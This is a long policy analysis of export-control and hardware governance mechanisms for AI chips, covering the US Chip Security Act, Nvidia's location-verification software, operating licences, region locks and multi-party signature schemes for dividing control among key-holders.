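Still, the sponsors moved away from remote control as they revised the bill. Cotton's version had no clause on kill switches, and it required Commerce to study ways of modifying "the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. It also called for a study of "workload verification", which means checking what a chip computes. Commerce had to require any extra mechanism it judged appropriate. Huizenga's text drops both subjects of study and lets Commerce decide whether to require improvements. It also states that the Act does not require changes to the physical hardware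 for location checks.

From the second year, Commerce must examine possible improvements, including "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of the chips. The department could then make the improvements a condition of export without a new vote in Congress. Critics who fear function creep have more reason to worry about this open-ended power than about the location check.

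### Objections from the industry and replies

Trade groups opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025 several of them, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. Transformer reports that they wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. The association opposed the bill again in March 2026 and, according to Infobae, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable.

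The Action Fund replies that Nvidia itself has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and that prototypes already run on H100 chips. The trade groups complain that nobody has proved the method on a global scale, and the Action Fund answers that only a deployment could supply that evidence. A signal-based check would not work in the data centres that have no connection to outside networks, but exporters could use audits there instead. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged committee members on the eve of the vote to support the bill, also presents the requirement as a technical safeguard against smuggling.

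Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could meet the Act's requirements, according to Infobae's account of the interview. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the only source for the claim is Foster. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November is better evidence, because a company that orders customers in many countries to verify their chips' locations with its software can hardly maintain that such software is impossible.

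The industry could still argue that the software is easy to cheat. Fleet Intelligence only works if the customer installs it, and its coverage figures don't show how many smuggled chips it has found. These doubts are more convincing for a determined smuggler than for an ordinary cloud company that risks losing a contract.

Cost is a weaker objection. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is well above the estimate Ansari cites for a smaller network. Even the higher figure is a tiny fraction of the $5 billion to $7 billion that the Action Fund estimates the chips smuggled in 2024 were worth.

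A September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the signal-based check is the cheapest of the permitted methods. Infobae, drawing on *MIT Technology Review*, reports that it is also the hardest to evade. If both are right, companies will tend to choose signals over audits. The servers already in place for most AI chips are Nvidia's, so a bill that is neutral about who runs them could in practice strengthen Nvidia's position.

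Another objection concerns security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory location checks would give attackers a new way into the chips, and that the damage could spread to American allies who rely on them. The Action Fund answers that the check would use the attestation functions that modern chips already have, and would have no access to the models or data on them. Any added software that communicates with an outside server may contain flaws, but the Act requires only a program that can read and report, which is much less dangerous than one that can shut chips down.

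The later text addresses several of the industry's complaints. Commerce would have a year instead of 180 days to impose the requirement, exporters could choose audits over electronic checks, and the Secretary could grant a waiver to protect competitiveness. Manufacturers evidently have some influence over the rules, but it is limited. Eastland recalls that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led the lobbying that removed another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package. A year later, similar opposition had not kept the Chip Security Act out.

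### Foster's plan for operating licences

Under the Chip Security Act, American authorities might learn that a chip was in China but could not switch it off. According to Infobae, Foster intends to close this gap by introducing a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to check its licence before it connected.

Foster's plan would be a much bigger change than making optional tracking compulsory. Under compulsory tracking, an owner whose chip fails a location check may face questions, a penalty or the loss of future supplies, but the chip keeps working. Under Foster's plan, the issuer of licences could stop chips that customers already have from working, a power that neither Nvidia's tool nor the Chip Security Act provides.

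Who would control the licences depends largely on details that Foster has yet to settle in a bill. Commerce could issue the licences itself, or write the conditions and let Nvidia issue them. Congress could require several independent signatures, as the designers of shared schemes would prefer. The plan would also need Nvidia and its competitors to build or activate a licence check in their products, whereas the location check can rely largely on functions recent chips already have.

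The plan's prospects are uncertain because it is only one representative's proposal. However, Foster's party is about to take control of the House, and he expects strong political pressure on companies to validate the location of their chips. Critics can fairly point out that a tool that only reports came first, then a bill to make reporting compulsory, and that one of the bill's sponsors now wants to add a requirement that chips have permission to operate.

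### China's questions about backdoors

Foreign buyers are the most likely to object to these tools. In 2025, China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether features such as location tracking could act as backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems, TRT World reports. Nvidia denied it, answering "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," according to the Action Fund.

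Nvidia's denial is consistent with its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, because the tool is a visible program with open code that the owner installs. Transformer likewise points out that location checks in general need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. To Nvidia, however, location checks raised the same commercial problem as backdoors and kill switches, because customers abroad who distrust American chips might buy elsewhere.

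Nvidia also wrote in its defence that "Software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", which supporters of the Act now use against it. At the time, users could decide whether to install such software, but Nvidia now makes that decision for neoclouds outside the United States. The software is still not a backdoor, but "controlled by the user" no longer describes it well.

The Chinese regulator's suspicion is also hard to dispel with a statement, because Nvidia can publish its agent's code but outsiders cannot inspect the silicon of a finished chip in the same way. Such distrust gives a manufacturer one reason to consider sharing control, since a buyer may accept a check by several parties that it would refuse from Nvidia or the US government alone.

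### How control is divided at present

The table shows who holds each power over the tools in use and those under discussion. The entries for the Chip Security Act follow Huizenga's June 2026 text.

| Tool | Who writes the rule | Who runs the servers | Who sees the data | Who can disable the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence, where optional | Nvidia sets the terms, and the owner decides whether to join | Nvidia | The owner and Nvidia, though Nvidia does not automatically get every customer's location | Nobody, through this tool |
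| Fleet Intelligence, where compulsory | Nvidia | Nvidia | The owner, Nvidia and, in audits, the Commerce Department | Nobody, through this tool; Nvidia can refuse further sales |
| Chip Security Act | The Secretary of Commerce, within limits that Congress sets | Open; audits need no servers | Whoever carries out the checks, and the Commerce Department when it asks | Nobody; the Act neither orders nor bans a kill switch |
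| Foster's licensing plan | Congress, if it passes a bill | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Whoever issues the licences |

Nvidia and the US government share the work of control, but either can impose a check without the other's agreement. Nvidia has the software, the servers and the customers, while the government has the power to compel. Nvidia made tracking compulsory for neoclouds without a law, and under the Act the Commerce Department could demand location data even if Nvidia objected. In terms of the threshold rule, this is closer to requiring one of two parties than both, so a foreign owner avoids a check only if both hold back.

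This evidence supports the critics' weaker claim. The first tool in wide use and the first bill near passage both leave the decisions to one manufacturer and one government, and foreign owners and their governments have no vote in either. The only serious limit on this control is technical, since the present tools cannot stop a chip from working.

The same cases give little support to the stronger claim that control must end up this way. They all come from one country and serve its export controls, which restrict what others may buy, and the people drafting such rules have little reason to give buyers a veto. A treaty between rival states would create different incentives, because each side would need assurance about the other's chips. No government or manufacturer has tried to build a jointly controlled tool and failed, so the absence of one from the table reflects what Nvidia and Washington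 wanted more than what engineers could make. The demonstration with Google's servers suggests that one of the four powers, running the landmarks, would be fairly easy to hand to somebody else.

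## How much power each kind of mechanism gives its holder

As the critics assume in their first premise, someone has to set the rules for any tool that constrains chips. That role can carry very little power or a great deal, depending on what the chip can do. Designers can limit this power in several ways, but most of these methods would also restrict a regulator that had a good reason to act.

### Reports, rules and licences

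Aarne and Petrie distinguish three kinds of mechanism: verification, rule sets and discretionary enforcement.

If a chip only offers verification, its owner can run anything on it. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor signs statements about the chip's work, and the owner decides which to share. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, explain how the processors could build such a statement from receipts. If three chips contribute X, Y and Z operations to training a model, their processors can combine the three receipts into one for X + Y + Z operations, then turn that into a statement that training took fewer than L operations. The recipient learns that the model is under the limit but not by how much. A location report can reveal just as little, because a chip can time its own signals to a landmark server without identifying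 itself, then sign only the statement that it is in a permitted area.

Proving that something has not happened takes far more evidence than proving that it has. A developer that wants to show it has trained no model above a certain size must produce receipts accounting for the full capacity of its data centres, including the hours when chips stood idle. Leaving out even a small part of that capacity could invalidate the proof, so an owner who agrees to prove a negative gives up much of the freedom to choose what to report.

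A rule set takes that decision away from the owner. The chip blocks work that breaks the rules, such as a training run above a fixed amount of computation, or the transfer of a powerful model to a chip without the same protections. The rules would normally be the same for every chip, so whoever writes them cannot easily single out one user. However, Petrie and colleagues warn that the rule-writer needs very few resources to exert great power over how people use the chips. A uniform rule can also affect some users more than others. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state.

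Rule-writers are limited by what a chip can detect. A search for weaknesses in software looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them, and a chip cannot detect who ultimately benefits from its work. This frustrates regulators, but it also protects users, because the chip cannot enforce rules that depend on who benefits.

Attempts to close loopholes could weaken this protection. A developer might get around a limit on model size by building a large system from several smaller models. Petrie and colleagues consider requiring an authenticated connection between each human user and the model. This would make the workaround harder, but it would also create a technical link between a computation and a person, which a later rule could use.

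Discretionary enforcement lets an authority treat one user differently from another, most obviously through operating licences. The issuer can act on reasons that a chip cannot check, such as a court judgment, an intelligence report or a grudge. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because an owner can block any stop signal sent to a chip. The issuer's power depends on which uses need a licence. A refusal shuts a company down if all use of its chips needs one, but only delays its next model, leaving present services running, if the requirement is limited to very large training runs.

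Governments have legitimate reasons to want this power. Verification does little against smugglers who take chips out of reach and stop reporting, but an issuer who learns of the theft can let the chips' licences lapse. Licences could also help a state that signed an agreement and then lost some chips. Other members might suspect it of hiding the chips in a secret data centre, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could reassure them by proving that it had denied those chips a licence. This would be harder than proving that a licence exists, which only requires showing the licence.

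Enforcement can also be voluntary, through what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. The owner chooses a rule set and locks it in for a fixed period, during which even the owner cannot remove it, and the chip can prove this to others. Two rival developers could each commit on condition that the other did the same. If they renewed their commitments well before the old ones expired, each would have some warning that the other meant to withdraw. This gives no outsider power over the chips, provided nobody forced the owner to commit.

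### When refusing to report costs a buyer its supply

Petrie and colleagues claim that verification without enforcement would give states no new coercive power. Aarne and Petrie argue that it would add no "directly restrictive capability", and conclude that it would not significantly increase governments' ability to abuse their power.

These claims are harder to defend when a government controls the supply of chips and cuts off any buyer who refuses to report. Aarne and Petrie write that buyers will comply only under the threat of some penalty outside the chip, and their first example is blocking further sales. Nvidia's rule for neoclouds outside the United States is similar, since the company can stop selling to any that will not use its tracking software.

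Aarne and Petrie are right that verification adds no direct means of restriction. A buyer who refuses to report keeps its existing chips, which still work. The government could already refuse sales before chips could sign reports.

The claims about coercion and abuse are harder to defend. A government could always demand written reports and threaten to cut off supplies, but a buyer could answer vaguely or falsely, and the government had to send inspectors to find out. Signed reports are much harder to fake, so the buyer has to choose between telling the truth and losing its supply. They also cost so little that a government could ask about every chip every day. Verification therefore makes the threat to cut off supplies more useful, even though it adds no new way to stop a chip.

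Some buyers would gain from this. By April 2025, Aarne and Petrie note, the United States had extended its export restrictions to several countries mainly because it feared that chips sent there would end up with Chinese users. A company in one of those countries that could prove where its chips were might be able to buy chips that the US government would otherwise withhold. The government still gains power over buyers whose purchases it would otherwise have allowed without conditions.

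The threat also affects some buyers more than others. A university that has just finished building a cluster could refuse to report for years without much harm to itself. A company competing to train the most capable models would soon fall behind without new chips, so its right to refuse is of little practical use.

A government could, in principle, also use the hardware for purposes other than security, such as requiring a cloud company to prove that it does not run a particular developer's models. The hardware does not prevent this, so any limit would have to come from law or from an agreement about what governments may ask.

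An update can also turn verification into enforcement. If a chip must install new firmware to keep running, the next version could make reporting compulsory. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to prevent forced reporting is to have no compulsory updates. However, owners can then leave security flaws unrepaired.

### Region locking

A region lock makes a chip stop or switch to a restricted mode unless it can show that it is close enough to an authorised landmark server. It uses the same signal timing as location verification, but the chip enforces the result itself. Aarne and Petrie consider it less open to abuse than per-device licensing, because the owner of the landmarks decides where chips may run but cannot treat one chip differently from another.

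That holds only as long as the landmark cannot identify the chip sending a request. Petrie and colleagues warn that if chips identify themselves, a landmark could shut one down by not replying to it. Chips could send their requests anonymously, though the landmark's owner might then ignore all anonymous requests. Chips could also accept landmarks run by several states, so that no state could shut down the chips in a place by itself.

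A region lock protects individual users best when its permitted areas are large. If a lock accepts replies within 10 milliseconds, which allows a distance of 1,500 kilometres, switching off the landmark could stop every locked chip in several countries, unless the chips had another landmark within range. A lock that requires a reply within 1 millisecond allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres, and the area within that range might contain one large data centre and little else. If a single company occupied that data centre, the lock's holder could single out that customer by choosing which location to cut off.

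Large areas and anonymous requests make the lock less useful against crime. Nobody can use it to stop a particular stolen chip that stays in a permitted region. It also doesn't stop a customer abroad from renting the chip over the internet.

### Signatures that work for every chip or none

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a licence in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) whose issuers also could not favour some places over others. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted component that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

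Each week's signatures would work on any device, because Buterin leaves out the chip number that O'Gara and colleagues say a licence could include. Anyone who has this week's signatures could therefore copy them for anyone else. Buterin adds that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record maintained jointly by many computers. The three bodies could then not pass the signatures secretly to a favoured user, and they would have no practical way to authorise one device without authorising all the others.

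Under Buterin's scheme, if AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe, the three bodies would stop signing and cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare. He would rather rely on legal liability, and would turn to this scheme only if convinced that the world needed something stronger. He likes it partly because chips that accept only universal signatures make exemptions hard to grant. Governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety laws, and he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI.

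The same property prevents the scheme from targeting a single offender. If one company illegally trained a dangerous model, the three bodies could stop it only by also stopping everyone else who used the same kind of chip, including any hospitals or weather services. They would probably hesitate to do this for anything short of a catastrophe.

The scheme also gives each of the three bodies considerable power. Because a chip needs all three signatures, any one body can stop the world's industrial AI hardware within about a week by refusing to sign. A government that dominated one body could not single out a target, but it could threaten the whole industry.

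Buterin concedes that the idea has flaws and would only buy time, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

### Computing that nobody can switch off

A designer can also limit what an authority can do to any target. Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline rule set that a chip would return to if its licence or current rules expired. They compare it to a bill of rights because it guarantees that certain kinds of computing are always allowed. The licensing scheme from RAND that leaves an unlicensed chip with 1% of its performance includes a crude version of this, since a company with 100,000 chips would keep the equivalent of 1,000. A baseline rule set would instead decide what to allow by the scale or type of the work.

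Chips could allow any computation in a small enough cluster. Each chip would have to confirm how many others it was connected to, and that the cluster's outside connection was too slow for it to work as part of a larger cluster. Aarne and Petrie suggest a size limit close to what malicious users could obtain anyway, for example by connecting gaming cards. A stricter limit would burden honest users without stopping malicious ones.

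Another option is to allow particular workloads permanently. An authority would sign a specific model with specific safeguards, and chips would always run it. If authorities approved most popular models this way, chips that only serve AI users might need no licence, and only developers of new systems would have to apply. But approvals could not be withdrawn, and people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release. A state that could approve its own models might also use this power to avoid rules that apply to everyone else.

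In both versions, the guarantee is hard to correct. A baseline would protect nobody if an authority could force chips to accept a new one, so any loophole in the original is likely to stay open. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline rule set would be very difficult to build into early versions of flexHEG. They also expect major states to reject any arrangement that could confine them to the baseline indefinitely, since that would shut them out of research on the most advanced AI.

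A simpler protection is to leave the mechanism out of most chips. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement functions only in specialised AI chips and never in personal devices, while Sastry and colleagues would exclude all small-scale and non-AI computing from such governance. Buterin thinks his scheme would discourage governments from extending it to consumer devices, because having to connect them every week to fetch a signature would be a nuisance.

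Exempting gaming cards leaves a gap, because a few cards are enough to run or adapt a small model. Aarne and Petrie concede that Nvidia's leading gaming cards are not dramatically weaker for AI than its leading data centre chips. They think governments could still exempt the cards, because there are probably too few to build a rival to the largest clusters, and anyone who bought a large share would attract attention. But Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised models may have dangerous capabilities despite needing little computing power. If such models became a serious threat, restricting new cards would do little good, since nobody could practically recall those already sold.

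Someone also has to decide which chips are exempt. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to renegotiate the exemptions as technology changes, and perhaps to set tighter limits on clusters of chips without flexHEG. These changes could bring new kinds of chip under the rules, but they could not add a guarantee processor to a gaming card already made without one.

### Limits on future rules

Permissive rules offer little security if whoever wrote them can later replace them with harsh ones. A ratchet prevents this by allowing the rules only to be loosened. Aarne and Petrie point out that a designer can achieve this simply by not making updates compulsory, because owners will then install only the changes that benefit them. Nobody could later impose regular reporting or a licence requirement that the original rules did not contain.

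The drawback is that the authority cannot add a restriction if it learns that a type of training is more dangerous than it thought, or that the firmware fails to block something it was meant to block. A ratchet that starts with loose rules is therefore safest for users and least useful to a regulator.

Aarne and Petrie describe a situation in which starting with strict limits might make sense. After a serious accident, governments agree that advanced AI is dangerous but not on how dangerous. New chips block all work above a moderate amount of computation, and the authority then signs exceptions for types of work it considers safe. Most of the world's chips would be older and unaffected at first, so the restricted ones could first be used in data centres that run only approved models.

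This kind of ratchet would give the authority holding it a lot of power. The authority could never withdraw permission it had already given, but every new kind of large-scale work would need its permission. It could approve one company's methods and leave a rival waiting.

Owners might also find it hard to turn down an update that is officially optional. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips used for research could be designed not to share advanced models with any chip whose firmware is too old to enforce restrictions on how those models are used. An owner who kept the old firmware would have to go without those models. As with verification, an owner's freedom to refuse would depend on how much they needed what the other side could withhold.

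A ratchet is the simplest example of a rule about future rules. A more ambitious version would permanently ban certain kinds of rule, even if the key-holders later signed them. Petrie and colleagues explain that this would need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update, and a formal language for rules that this layer could check. Engineers would have to get the firmware almost perfectly right the first time. The language would have to be general enough for rules that nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough to define exactly what counts as a "backdoor" or a "kill switch".

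Fairness is even harder to define in code. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise enough ban on future rules that favour or harm particular states. Narrower bans should be easier to write. For instance, the permanent layer could reject any rule containing a list of device numbers, although a rule-writer might still single out a target by the kind of model it uses. Petrie and colleagues add that people with the power to make rules may not choose to limit that power.

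### Silencing one lawful company

Suppose a government wants to silence a foreign AI company that has broken no law. The company runs a popular chatbot on 20,000 AI chips in a data centre it shares with other firms. It operates in a country whose courts protect it, so the government cannot seize the machines or have their electricity cut off. The government can use only the powers that the chips' design gives to whoever controls the mechanism. The table assumes that the government alone holds these powers and that each design works as intended.

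| Design | Can the government silence the company? | What else would it have to shut down? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Not directly, but it can cut off new chips if the company refuses to report | Nothing |
| Rule set | Only if a rule can describe something distinctive about the company's models | Any other models that fit the description |
| Licence for each device | Yes, by not renewing the company's licences | Nothing |
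| Licence for large training runs only | No, but it can block the next large model | Nothing |
| Region lock with anonymous requests | Yes, by closing the area around the data centre | Every other locked chip in that area |
| Buterin's signatures | Only by stopping everyone, if it controls one of the three bodies | Industrial AI hardware with the component, worldwide |
| Device licences with a baseline rule set | Partly; small clusters and approved models keep running | Nothing |
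| Device licences for data centre chips only | Yes, except for models small enough to run on consumer chips | Nothing |
| Ratchet | Not if the rules already allow the company's work | Nothing; it can only withhold future exceptions |
| Ban on rules that list devices | Only through an indirect description, as with an ordinary rule set | Any other models that fit the description |

Licensing each device separately is the only design that makes it easy for a government to cut off a single company. The government could withhold new licences without announcing anything or inconveniencing anyone else. The company would notice only that its licences had not arrived, and the government could blame a technical fault or a slow security review.

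An ordinary rule set would be clumsier. A ban on models above a certain size would also hit the company's competitors, possibly including some in the government's own country. A ban on the exact file containing the chatbot's model would be too narrow, since the company could evade it by changing a few numbers in the file. But receipts can trace a model back to the start of its training, so a rule could in principle block every model descended from a particular training run. That rule would be the same for everyone but affect only one company. Its one advantage over a lapsed licence is that every other owner could read it, if the rules were as open as the rest of the flexHEG design.

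If the chips allowed only verification, the government's best option would be to put pressure on the data centre's owner. It could demand proof that none of the owner's chips ran the company's models, and threaten to stop supplying new chips. The owner has other customers to consider and might well end its contract with the company. The company would then lose its computers even though no chip had blocked any work.

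A baseline rule set would protect the company's chatbot more than it would protect its research. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, but a finished model can answer questions on far fewer. If the baseline allowed clusters large enough to hold the model, the company could divide its 20,000 chips into many separate groups and keep the service running. Otherwise, the chatbot could keep running only if an authority had permanently approved its model before the dispute began. In either case, the government could prevent the company from training a successor.

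With Buterin's signatures, a government trying to stop one company would also have to stop its own country's AI companies, so the plan would make sense only if it were willing to do enormous damage. The region lock gives its holder an intermediate amount of power, which depends on the size of the permitted area. Closing an area the size of a country would cause a diplomatic crisis, but closing one a few kilometres across might draw complaints only from other firms in the same building.

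All of these answers could change if the government also controlled the firmware and could make chips install new versions. It could then replace a region lock, or even Buterin's universal signatures, with a licence for each device. A ratchet, a fixed baseline or the absence of the necessary hardware would still limit the government, because an update cannot remove the first two or add missing hardware. These designs would also leave an honest regulator least able to correct a mistake.

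## Dividing control among several key-holders

A government can use device licences to silence a company only if it can withhold them without anyone else's agreement. If the chip also accepts licences signed by other countries, the company needs only one of those countries to help. The danger of a powerful mechanism therefore depends heavily on whether the critics are right in their fourth premise, that control cannot be reliably divided. The premise is wrong as a claim about cryptography, because a chip that can check one signature can also count several. Whether the key-holders would act independently is a harder question, which cryptography does not settle.

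### Separate signatures or a shared key

In a multi-signature scheme, each key-holder has its own signing key. The chip stores the matching public keys and the number of signatures it requires, *k*. Petrie and Aarne write out the check as a short program, which works like this:

1. The chip computes the hash of the new firmware.
2. It takes the first signature and looks up the signer. If the signer is not on its list, it ignores the signature.
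3. It also ignores the signature if it has already counted a valid one from the same signer, so nobody can vote twice.
4. Otherwise it checks the signature with that signer's public key and, if the signature is valid, adds one to the count.
5. It repeats this for the other signatures and accepts the firmware as soon as the count reaches *k*. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the firmware.

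The key-holders do not have to meet or sign at the same time. In *Governable AI* (2025), a proposal for a device that enforces rules on AI systems, each signer plugs a USB key into a terminal. The terminal sends the hash of the new rules to the USB key, and a chip inside the USB key produces the signature. The rules can then travel over an insecure channel, because the device would detect any change. The proposal allows any *M* of *N* authorised people to approve a rule and compares this to a vote by a parliamentary majority.

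A threshold signature gets a similar result with only one signing key, which the key-holders share. The cryptographer Adi Shamir invented a way to share a secret number among five people so that any two can recover it. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points fix the line and so reveal the secret, but one point is no help, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. Replacing the line with a parabola, which takes three points to fix, raises the requirement to three people.

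In a threshold signature, each key-holder uses its share of the secret to compute part of a signature, and any *k* of these parts combine into one ordinary signature without anyone recovering the secret. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a threshold scheme as one in which the parties carry out an operation jointly while the key stays divided among them. The chip needs only one public key, and the signature does not show how many people took part.

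Separate signatures show who approved a decision, which matters if the decision turns out to be an abuse. They also let each key-holder choose its own signature method. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a paper on the custody of digital assets, explains that a member can switch to a method that resists quantum computers by registering a new public key and retiring the old one, without changing the voting rule. Until everyone has switched, a decision that relies on even one older key is only as secure as that key. A forger would still need the other signatures, but some of those signers may be dishonest.

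The shared key has an advantage on chips already in use. According to the same paper, its own method needs a checker that can run new logic, so it cannot help where an older system checks only one fixed signature. An AI chip that accepts only its manufacturer's signature has this limitation. A threshold signature would pass such a chip's check as an ordinary signature, provided that a threshold version of the manufacturer's signature method exists. In principle, a manufacturer could therefore divide its present key among several parties and share control of chips it has already sold. However, no outsider could be sure that the manufacturer had deleted every copy of the whole key. Key-holders who do not want to rely on the manufacturer's word would have to generate a key jointly before the chips are made.

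Threshold signatures are also less settled. NIST published the final version of its call for reference designs, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), in January 2026. It was still in the preliminary phase that September and October, with 24 preview talks scheduled over four days. Separate signatures need only methods that chips already use, so they are the more likely choice for an early shared design.

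Somebody must be able to replace a key-holder. Petrie and Aarne would let an update change the list of signers or the number of signatures required. This is useful if a key is stolen, but it also means that under a three-of-five rule, any three key-holders could sign an update that removes the other two. Changing these rules should therefore require more signatures than an ordinary decision. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for firmware, with a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range.

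Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, avoids the problem by building the public keys into the chip's circuits, where nobody can change them. However, this also prevents anyone from removing a corrupt key-holder from chips already sold. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does not compromise them all. He also wants backups of the keys in several places, because an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Each backup can itself be stolen, which is a further reason to require several parties to cooperate to use the keys.

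### Why licences and restrictions need different thresholds

When *k* of *n* key-holders must sign a new rule, the smallest group that can block it has *n* − *k* + 1 members, because its refusal leaves only *k* − 1 to sign. Aarne and Petrie write that a state with *n* − *k* votes could block new rules by itself, which is one vote too few. If three of five must sign, two refusals still leave three signatures, enough to pass the rule. The error does not affect their argument, but a state that relied on it in a negotiation would end up without a veto.

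With five key-holders, the possible thresholds work out as follows.

| Signatures required (*k*) | Key-holders needed to issue a licence or adopt a restriction | Key-holders who must refuse to disable a chip or block a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to six, or *n* + 1 in general, so designers cannot make both approval and refusal difficult. They have to decide which is more dangerous, and the answer differs between licences and restrictions.

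The danger with licences is that key-holders will refuse them, and with restrictions that they will approve them, so Aarne and Petrie favour a low threshold for licences and a high one for restrictions. With five key-holders, a licence would need one signature, so a chip would stop only if all five refused, and a restriction would need all five signatures. If a licence also needed five, any one key-holder could stop the chip. If designers insisted on the same number for both, three would be the obvious compromise, but any three key-holders could then disable any chip and impose any rule.

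Ansari describes a proposal under which certain operations would need approval from all or a majority of a set of governments, and comments that this could reduce any one party's control over the off switch. That is true if a majority is enough. But if a licence needs every government's signature, each government has its own off switch, because it can refuse to sign. Buterin's three weekly signatures likewise give each signer an off switch.

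A threshold of one protects users well but weakens enforcement. Any of the five key-holders could keep chips running for a smuggler, or for a domestic company that the other four wanted to stop. With a threshold of two, an offender would need two key-holders to protect it, and an innocent company would still be safe unless four turned against it. This looks like a better compromise if the key-holders expect each other to shield their own companies.

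Key-holders who can update the firmware can raise the number of signatures a licence needs. A low licence threshold is therefore secure only if firmware updates require wide agreement.

### When everyone must sign and the rules expire

Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme for flexHEG chips has three parts. Every key-holder must sign a change to the rules. Each version of the firmware expires after a period such as three months, so one key-holder cannot keep the old rules in force indefinitely by refusing to sign. If the key-holders cannot agree on a new version, a fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old one, so one key-holder's refusal is not enough to make the firmware lapse.

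Requiring unanimity protects each key-holder from the rest. Under a majority rule, several states could combine against one rival, for instance to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. But unanimity also lets the key-holder least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be. Adding key-holders makes it more likely that one of them is very relaxed about the risks, and agreement takes longer to reach.

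Even a rule that every key-holder approves has no effect if the chip's owner never installs it. To make owners install updates, the firmware contains an expiry date. A clock on the chip tracks the time, and the chip locks down if nobody has installed a newer version by that date. Aarne and Petrie would start with a short period, perhaps a month, so that engineers can fix early mistakes quickly. The period could become longer as the firmware matured, and shorter again if AI began to advance so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

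They also consider leaving updates voluntary but requiring owners to report which version they run and threatening retaliation against those who fall behind. If chips can return to older firmware, an owner could install the new version, report it and then switch back. If they can't, a state could delay its own update until the others had installed theirs, and for a while it would be the only one able to break the new rules.

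Expiry, however, gives each key-holder a chance to blackmail the others at every deadline. A new version needs every signature, so any one key-holder can make all the world's flexHEG chips lock down by refusing to sign. Normally its own chips would lock down too, which should discourage it. But a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules, as Aarne and Petrie fear, could refuse to sign and keep computing while its rivals' data centres stopped.

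Majority extension prevents a single key-holder from posing that threat, since the others can keep the old rules in force, but a group can still pose it. With three key-holders, extending the old version takes two signatures, so two refusals block it. Aarne and Petrie note that two of the three could therefore collude to make demands of the third. The two might not even have to shut down their own chips. They have enough signatures for a valid extension, and nothing in the basic scheme stops them from signing one in private and giving it only to their own data centres.

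Requiring only one signature for an extension would solve this, because the third key-holder could extend the old rules for itself. But each key-holder could then also escape a new rule it had publicly accepted. In general, if *m* of *n* key-holders can extend the old version, then *m* of them can secretly stay on it, and *n* − *m* + 1 can threaten everyone with a lockdown. Under majority rule, both numbers are two for three key-holders and four for seven. Adding key-holders makes both kinds of collusion harder but slows unanimous rule changes.

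Some people might welcome the power to hold up the system. Aarne and Petrie mention that a group could use it to insist on stricter safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits. One could argue that advanced AI affects everyone so deeply that its development should continue only while all the major parties consent. This power is more acceptable if a lockdown affects only the chips used for AI research, while those that run existing services fall back on a baseline rule set. A key-holder could then stop its rivals' research without disrupting their hospitals. That would reduce the damage from a deadlock, but it might also make a state that was behind in AI more willing to cause one.

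### Two conflicting versions

All the key-holders might sign a stricter version of the rules while a few of them secretly extend the old version for use in their own data centres. Both files would carry valid signatures, and a chip that received only the extension could not detect that the stricter version exists.

The underlying difficulty is that a signature does not show what else its owner approved. As Petrie and Aarne point out, anyone can prove that a key-holder signed an update by showing the signature. But proving that a key-holder did not sign something would probably require reliable records from every device that contains its key.

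A high threshold helps prevent key-holders from approving contradictory rules, because any two groups large enough to approve something must overlap. Two groups of *k* out of *n* share at least 2*k* − *n* members. If three of five must sign, at least one key-holder has to sign both versions, and if four of five must sign, at least three do. If two of five are enough, two different pairs could approve the two versions without anyone signing twice. If both versions come to light, separate signatures show who signed both, whereas an ordinary threshold signature may not.

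Chips could also report which firmware version they are running, a check called attestation, and rollback protection would stop them from returning to an older one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this protection critical for firmware rules that change over time. But attestation works only on chips that can be found, and Aarne and Petrie expect a dishonest state to claim that some of its chips were lost in transit when it had really moved them to a secret data centre.

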